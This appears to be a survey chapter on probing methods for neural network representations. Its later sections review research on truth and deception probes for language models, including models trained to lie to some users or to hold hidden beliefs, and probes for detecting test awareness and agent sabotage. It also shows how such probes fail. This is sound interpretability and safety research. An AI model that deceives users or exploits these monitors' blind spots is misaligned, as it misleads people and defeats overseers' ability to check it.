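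The reversal comes from the control task. Between layers 1 and 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang explain that layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word more easily there and use it to guess the tag. At layer 2 the word is harder to identify, yet the real tags are nearly as easy to predict, so the probe must be relying more on something else. Word identity therefore explains layer 1's small lead on the real tags, but this doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

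The same explanation raises a difficulty for control tasks, which assume that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe. That accuracy also depends on the activation, because a probe can give "boy" its random tag only if it can tell from the activation that the word is "boy". Li and colleagues tested the assumption by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If only the probe mattered, the scores should have been about the same. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 48.8% on GPT-2 and 35.8% on the copy, and that of a probe with hidden layers was 69.6% and 45.7%.

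They also tried a method without a separate classifier. They kept GPT-2 frozen and learned vectors to place before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag. With the trained model, this method reached 94.3% accuracy on real tags. With random weights it reached only 13.1%, barely above the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. By that comparison, the method learns almost nothing on its own. Yet it scored 74.5% on the random tags, which makes it the least selective of the three methods. The two controls disagree, which suggests that selectivity is mainly useful for comparing probes at the same site, where the activations are the same. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to identify in one than in the other.

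### The argument for the strongest probe

Hewitt and Liang took it for granted that a good probe should be unable to learn the task by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this. They argued that if probing is supposed to find out how much information activations hold about a property, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information. For a property $T$ and an activation $R$,

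$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the property, the average number of bits needed to communicate its value, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows the activation. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every activation. But a probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, measured on enough data, can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. So

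$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no reason to limit the probe's size. There is also no need to choose between saying that the activations contain the structure and saying that the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from activations that contain the information.

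The argument then challenges probing itself. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, the activations can't hold less either, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same holds for any property and any network that meets this condition, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT.

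Pimentel and colleagues still thought comparisons useful, and proposed a replacement for control tasks. A control function $c$ changes the activations and leaves the labels alone, for example by replacing each activation with a static vector for the word. The gain is the information lost by doing so:

$$I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" used deep probes to estimate how much more information multilingual BERT carries than fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. BERT added information about parts of speech in only five of them. In English the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy of the part-of-speech tags. For the grammatical relation between a word and its governor, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never more than about 12%. The paper concludes that part-of-speech tagging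 is a poor test of what a network gets from context, since the word alone determines the tag in most cases.

In the other six languages, the estimated gain was negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish, although the true gain can't be negative. The researchers explain that their probes had limited data and came closer to the ideal with fastText than with BERT. The results of even very strong probes therefore depended on how easily the probes could learn the property, as well as on how much information the representations contained.

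Their criticism of control tasks is stronger. Each word always has the same random tag, so the control task has no ambiguity and a lookup table solves it as well as any method can. This makes it very unlike a real linguistic task. Favouring selective probes also means favouring probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

### Are the two controls equivalent?

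Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rearranged the probe's cross-entropy as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from an informative activation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. This supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction. When one layer gives a lower cross-entropy than another, the probe may just have fitted the true probabilities more closely at that layer.

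When measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, selectivity and gain estimate the same mutual information with nearly the same error. If the randomisation is perfect, the errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations. Belinkov therefore calls the two criteria almost equivalent.

Both parts of the evidence have weaknesses. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the word determines the label and can usually be identified from the activation, so the labels and activations aren't independent. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found. In the experiments, Zhu and Rudzicz scored more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria in three languages. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They considered this high agreement because the correlations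 between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion were about as low. But even with a correlation of 0.16, the two criteria could easily select different probes.

### Measuring how easy a property is to extract

The main reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares an encrypted document with the readable original. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, even though the original is more useful, because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to recover the topic, including any needed to break the encryption. A network can similarly make information in its input easier to use, as ResNet-50 did when its later layers made objects easier for a linear probe to name. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic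 Probing* (2021) likewise lists the rule that processing never adds information among the features of information theory that clash with intuitions about machine learning.

Pimentel and colleagues had conceded that BERT might make syntax easier to extract. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not offer a definition themselves. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is wide enough.

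*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov (2020), offers a definition based on compression. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but the receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to communicate it count towards the total.

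In the "online" version they never send the probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and retraining after $t_1, t_2, \dots$ examples, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

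where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after $t_i$ examples. Take 1,000 singular or plural labels, which cost 1 bit each without compression. Suppose that a probe needs 100 examples to learn the property, and from then on gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, at 0.152 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the same probe needs 500 examples on other activations, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.152, or 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the description length is more than twice as long when the property is harder to learn.

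A "variational" version sends the probe's weights explicitly, with no more precision than they need, and counts the bits used for both the weights and the labels. Training the probe to minimize this total also removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. These are the results for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

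| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On the static word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but still needs a longer code for them. The random tags need longer codes because they require a larger probe. At layer 1, pruning left 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

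Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy, but not by description length. Voita and Titov also compared trained and randomly initialised versions of ELMo on seven tasks. The codes were shorter for the trained version with one exception, coreference at layer 2, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version (54.3 against 56.8) but the online code was shorter for the trained version (55 against 65).

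Layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2 on the real tags, so it leads again by this measure after losing its lead under selectivity.

### Information usable by a limited class of probes

Hewitt and colleagues define ease of extraction differently, by limiting the functions that may do the extracting. For a class of probes $\mathcal{G}$, such as all linear ones, the remaining uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the best probe in the class, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

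$$H_{\mathcal{G}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[R](T)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{G}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{G}}(T \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every possible function, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, processing can increase the usable information. In the XOR example, the activations fully determine agreement, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe minimizes cross-entropy by giving both answers a probability of ½ every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a later layer computed agreement and stored it along a single direction, the linearly usable information would rise to 1 bit, while the mutual information would stay the same.

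This changes the dispute over simple and complex probes, because choosing a class of probes becomes a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property. Within that class, one should find the best probe. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of class open. They add that using description length doesn't avoid the choice, because one still has to decide what kind of probe to compress with. Neither measure shows what the network itself can extract. Its later layers are more powerful than a linear classifier but far less powerful than an arbitrary function, and training has fixed them for other purposes.

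Belinkov notes that some studies got higher accuracy from complex probes but found the same ranking of representations. In such cases, the choice of probe matters little. But rankings can change when researchers use selectivity. He also describes a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probe sizes, which shows how much complexity each gain in accuracy requires.

Usable information also gives a better way to compare activations with static word vectors. The usual method trains one probe on each and subtracts the scores. Suppose that a layer held the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love", and nothing for words like "boy". Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the layer would score worse than static vectors, even though it holds exactly what they lack. Conditional probing therefore gives both probes the word vector $b$, and adds the activation $h$ for only one of them:

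$$\mathrm{PERF}([b; h]) - \mathrm{PERF}([b; 0])$$

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, with zeros in place of the missing activation. The difference measures what the activation adds to the word vector, so discarding information that the word vector already supplies does not lower the layer's score.

For ELMo, plain subtraction shows that layer 1 adds 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags and layer 2 adds 0.16, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 still adds more, but about half of the gap was due to information about the word itself, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a 2019 model based on BERT, part-of-speech information appears to fade in the later layers when measured by plain subtraction. Conditional probing shows that the part supplied by context lasts much longer, and that most of what fades was already in the word vector.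 For named entities and sentiment, the correction did not change the pattern across layers.

### Fitting the control to the shortcut

A control rules out only the explanation it was designed for. Truong (2026) makes this point about several existing controls in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Control tasks address memorisation, and description length addresses the effort a probe needs. In erasure experiments, removing randomly chosen directions controls for the number of dimensions removed. Control tasks are also hard to apply beyond single words, because they depend on the same word recurring with the same random label. Belinkov observes that the equivalent for a property of a whole sentence isn't clear.

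Recent studies therefore design random labels to control for the shortcut most likely to inflate their probe's accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied each activation from the written reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation alone. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

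They built two controls to measure this. The first gives all activations at the same position a single random label, so a probe can learn the label only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at that position but removes any connection between the labels and individual activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

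| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 reasoning tasks. Position alone predicts a little, and the probes do far better. The probe for Qwen failed on one task, questions about causal judgement, where it scored 0.524, slightly below the control with one random label per position. Mehrafarin and Konstas can therefore rule out position as the main explanation for the probes' accuracy on most tasks, but their controls don't address other shortcuts, such as which word the model had just written.

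Surface differences between texts are harder to remove. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model's training data included the questions of a benchmark. Such a probe learns to separate the model's activations for the suspect questions from those for questions it can't have seen. If the unseen questions are newer, they also differ in topic and style, and earlier work had shown that a classifier could often tell the two sets apart without using the model. Random labels don't control for this, because the surface differences predict the real labels. Braun therefore adds a second control, the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences alone, and counts only the probe's advantage over it.

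On Pythia models, even correcting for surface differences between the two sets of text was not enough. Braun estimated how much these differences would make accuracy vary from layer to layer, and subtracted the estimate. The correction was largest where the texts differed most, as it should be, but it was also very noisy. Across different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the probe's result would by chance. One comparison had looked like clear evidence of contamination, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun included the correction's uncertainty. The study reported no contamination, even in models whose developers had deliberately trained them on the test questions.

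## Checking that a probe reads the property it is named for

A probe can beat all of these controls and still read a property other than the one it is named for. Suppose that every true statement in a dataset is also widely believed and no false one is. The labels for "true" and "widely believed" are then identical, so training on either gives the same probe. Testing on held-out statements from the same dataset can't show which property the probe reads, because the labels agree there too. Control tasks can't show it either, because they only measure how much the probe can memorise. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels in the training data perfect aliasing. If the labels agree only most of the time, the second property is a confounder, and the probe may read either property or a mixture.

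The problem is most serious for probes named after truth, lying or deception. Researchers hope to use these probes to find out whether a language model believes what it says, but they have no independent record of its beliefs to check the labels against.

### A worked example

Jayabahu built a game in which the answer a model should give can differ from the truth. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

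In an invented example, each activation has two coordinates. The first is the true bit, and the second is three times the prescribed answer, as if the model represented the answer more strongly than the truth. We fit a difference-of-means probe for truth on ally trials only. The class means are (1, 3) for true and (0, 0) for false, so the direction is (1, 3) and the score is $h_1 + 3h_2 - 5$.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
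|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | −4 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (0, 3) | 4 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The ally-fitted probe classifies every ally trial correctly, including new ones, and every rival trial incorrectly. If the true bit had the larger coordinate instead, the same procedure would give the direction (3, 1) and classify all four trials correctly. Accuracy on ally trials is 100% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. With the original coordinates, fitting on all four trials gives class means of (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so the direction is (1, 0), which does not depend on the prescribed answer.

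Jayabahu ran the real experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after training it with rewards until it lied to every rival. The ally-fitted truth probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so it ranked almost every pair of trials backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for any fixed set of scores

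$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

The failed truth probe therefore predicts the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. The second probe shows that the true bit was still linearly decodable, although the first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for truth might, on its own, suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

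The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may just read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial then stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, although no model lied reliably in that version. Aliasing also does not always reverse a probe. One Llama model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probe fitted on its ally trials still scored 0.815 on rival trials.

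### Early truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a natural case of the same problem. They rebuilt an existing truth probe on LLaMA-30B, trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested it on scientific facts. They then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

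| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after more training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last row were also trained on the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, but their accuracy on negated facts was still poor. The scores below 50% suggest that the first probes had learned to respond to familiar pairings, such as "earth" with "orbits the sun". A probe that did this would call both the original sentence and its negation true, so it would get every negated statement wrong.

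Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could be mistaken for truth in such data, including "commonly believed", "easily verified online" and "in the style of Wikipedia". Ruling them all out is difficult because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to verify. If some labels are wrong, a probe that reads common belief may score higher than one that reads truth.

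Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, was an attempt to do without labels. It pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no", giving two inputs $x^+$ and $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second pushes the probe away from outputting ½ for everything. The hope was that few features besides the model's knowledge would fit this pattern. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that every yes/no feature of the question fits it perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The probabilities sum to one and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are zero.

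The proof does not show which feature a probe will learn, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion, although the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether her word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. They conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, much as the larger coordinate decided the result in the worked example.

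### Deception probes and their prompts

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions. The researcher puts the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after a prompt to act as an honest person and after a prompt to act as a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two contexts using the activations on the statement. Its training labels therefore record which instruction the model received.

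Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), varying the instruction pair, layer, set of facts and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

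They take this to mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different wordings pick out different kinds of deception. To support this, they wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception and generated a test set for each. The matching probe was among the best three on 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. But they created the deceptive test examples by prompting the model to deceive, so a probe that recognised such instructions could also succeed. Jayabahu found that instruction-pair probes could tell the two instructions apart even when the inserted text made no claim and so could not be a lie.

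The probe trained with the standard instruction pair also raised false alarms on harmless fiction and, in one scenario, on a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson encouraged to downplay problems. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a test set in which models were pressured to misstate facts they knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374. The best of the 16 specialised probes reached 0.697, although the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

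Role-play can also make probes miss falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave three models 15 personas, such as a conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal assistant role. This definition is debatable because a model playing a character may not be trying to deceive anyone, but a user would receive the same false information either way.

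In their ordinary test, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the personas, so the system prompt alone gave away the label. In a second test, they put both answers after the same persona prompt. A third test set truth against compliance with instructions. It asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B:

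| Contrast in the probe's training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
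| As above, plus questions with prescribed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the label. The next two barely changed, but they also ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above right answers that didn't. Of the eight existing probes in the study, seven scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and the eighth had ranked answers backwards in the ordinary test. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these confounders.

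Prompted lies may also differ from lies that a model has learned to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

### When truth directions transfer

These failures do not show that models lack a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements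 and a true one counts as the lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | Same kind | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of statement | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of statement | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | About as high as the best single-kind probe |

The score of 0.28 makes sense if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. The score of 0.55 is harder to interpret. On expectation-inverted lies, a probe that read only literal truth would score near 0, and one that read only what the user expects would score near 1.

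The last row shows that a direction that worked for every kind existed, but training on one kind didn't find it. Poor transfer is therefore evidence about a particular probe, and better-chosen training data may fix it. But the successful direction can't represent only literal truth, because the expectation-inverted data include true statements labeled as lies. Ying and colleagues warn that a probe trained on many kinds of deception could still miss a new one.

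They could predict transfer almost perfectly from the angle between two probes' directions, provided they measured it in the right way. For directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test activations with covariance $\Sigma$, they used

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

A cosine similarity that weights each direction by how much activations vary along it explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Activations barely vary along most directions, so two probes can differ there and still classify everything the same way, but the ordinary cosine counts those differences.

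Negation has a similar explanation. According to Jayabahu's summary, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether a statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

Other studies also report successful transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual recall, though truth directions failed on harder tasks. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that falsehood probes caught more sabotage by AI agents than a language-model monitor with the same false-alarm rate. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found the three main directions along which a small Llama model's activations varied between honest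 and deceptive personas, and trained probes on those three coordinates alone. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, but some scores within a single dataset fell.

But a probe that transfers well may still read a different property from the one it is named for, because two properties can coincide in many datasets. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied probes for whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their incorrect ones. In cases where they did the opposite, the probes often ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones.

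### Checks to run

The most direct check is to collect examples that would be labelled differently by the property and by its likely substitutes, and to report the probe's score on them separately. If the labels match in most cases, a single average can hide the fact that the probe is reading a substitute. Such examples can also improve the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. On these questions, the correct answer was neither the instructed answer nor the likely one, since the model assigned the instructed answer more than 99% of the probability.

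The resulting probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because its training data targeted that confounder. Its scores on the persona tests, which stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models, are better evidence. This approach only covers confounders that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of the study's confounder tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so it must have relied on something else. Examples of real deception may also be unavailable if nobody has yet caught the model lying, as Jayabahu points out.

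Researchers should also test a probe on whole domains left out of its training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on half of their categories of lie and tested them on the other half. Their detectors were fine-tuned language models, not probes on frozen activations, but the check works the same way for both. The AUROC was 0.95 on the categories used in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A random split of all the examples would have produced only the higher figure.

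Prompt wordings also need to be varied. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined difference-of-means probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The probes contrast prompts announcing a test with prompts suggesting ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Adding more wordings would make such comparisons considerably more reliable, while adding more test items would barely help.

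Finally, a researcher who compares conditions should fit one probe, freeze it and score it in all of them. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt for the ally and rival game. A single frozen probe, fitted on a separate reference prompt, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials across the variants. Probes refitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which could wrongly suggest that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. On one variant, both kinds of probe were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

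A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a direction from the game with a stated bit to the version where Gemma had to infer the bit, the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. It is best to report both scores, because the frozen probe tests whether the same direction still works in the new condition, while the refitted probe tests whether the property is still decodable there.

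## Removing a probed property to see whether the model needs it

A probe can correctly detect a property that the model does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a chosen property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To hold tense constant, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, out of 392,702 training pairs in a public dataset. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample in which tense varied. They repeated this for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

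They then froze the models and probed their sentence vectors, using test sentences with both values of the property. These are the results for one recurrent network, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
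| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. In the last two columns, the models started from random word vectors instead of vectors pretrained on other text. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points, which means that much of the information the probe detected had come from the pretrained vectors. Accuracy was still above chance, and about the same whether or not the property varied.

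Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial version of the task, in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. Probes could still tell whether a string contained the letter "c", even when the researchers had inserted it into half of the strings at random. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

These experiments show that using the property would not have helped the models with their training task, but the models may still have used it. To test this directly, a researcher has to remove the property from a trained model's activations and see what happens to the output.

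### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the property at one site. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, stop.
2. Edit the activations at that site until a newly trained linear probe does no better than that guess either.
3. Let the model compute its output from the edited activations, and measure how much worse it does its own task.
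4. Repeat step 3 after deleting the same number of random directions, to find out how much damage any edit of that size would do.
5. Attach the correct labels to the edited activations and retrain the part of the model after the site. If performance doesn't return, the edit removed more than the property.

"Amnesic Probing" tested erasure on the last layer of BERT. In the main experiment, BERT could see every word and only had to output it again, which it did correctly 94.12% of the time. Erasing coarse parts of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb) lowered this to 61.92%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it to 89.65%. Erasing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, although a probe had identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, the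 probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy, but six are too few to rule out a correlation.

Elazar and colleagues hid words and had BERT guess them. Erasing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Erasing information at random barely affected conjunctions and determiners. The errors were more informative than the drop in accuracy. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect from a model that had lost track of grammatical category.

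### Three ways to erase a property

The procedure depends on how the researcher carries out the second step. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed for removing gender bias from word vectors. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no probe succeeds. If $w_i$ is the unit direction of the $i$-th probe, the edited activation is

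$$h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h, \qquad P_i = I - w_i w_i^\top$$

Each $P_i$ subtracts the activation's component along $w_i$. With more than two labels, a probe has one row of weights per label, and each round removes the activation's components along all of these rows.

The six invented activations from the worked example of probe training show why one round of deletion is not enough. Deleting the better probe's direction, (4, 1), leaves only each activation's position along (−1, 4), given by $-h_1 + 4h_2$. This value is 5, 12 and 7 for the singular subjects at (3, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 3), and 4, −1 and 6 for the plural ones at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). A new probe with a threshold of 4.5 still classifies five of the six correctly. A second round would delete the only remaining dimension and any other information the activations held.

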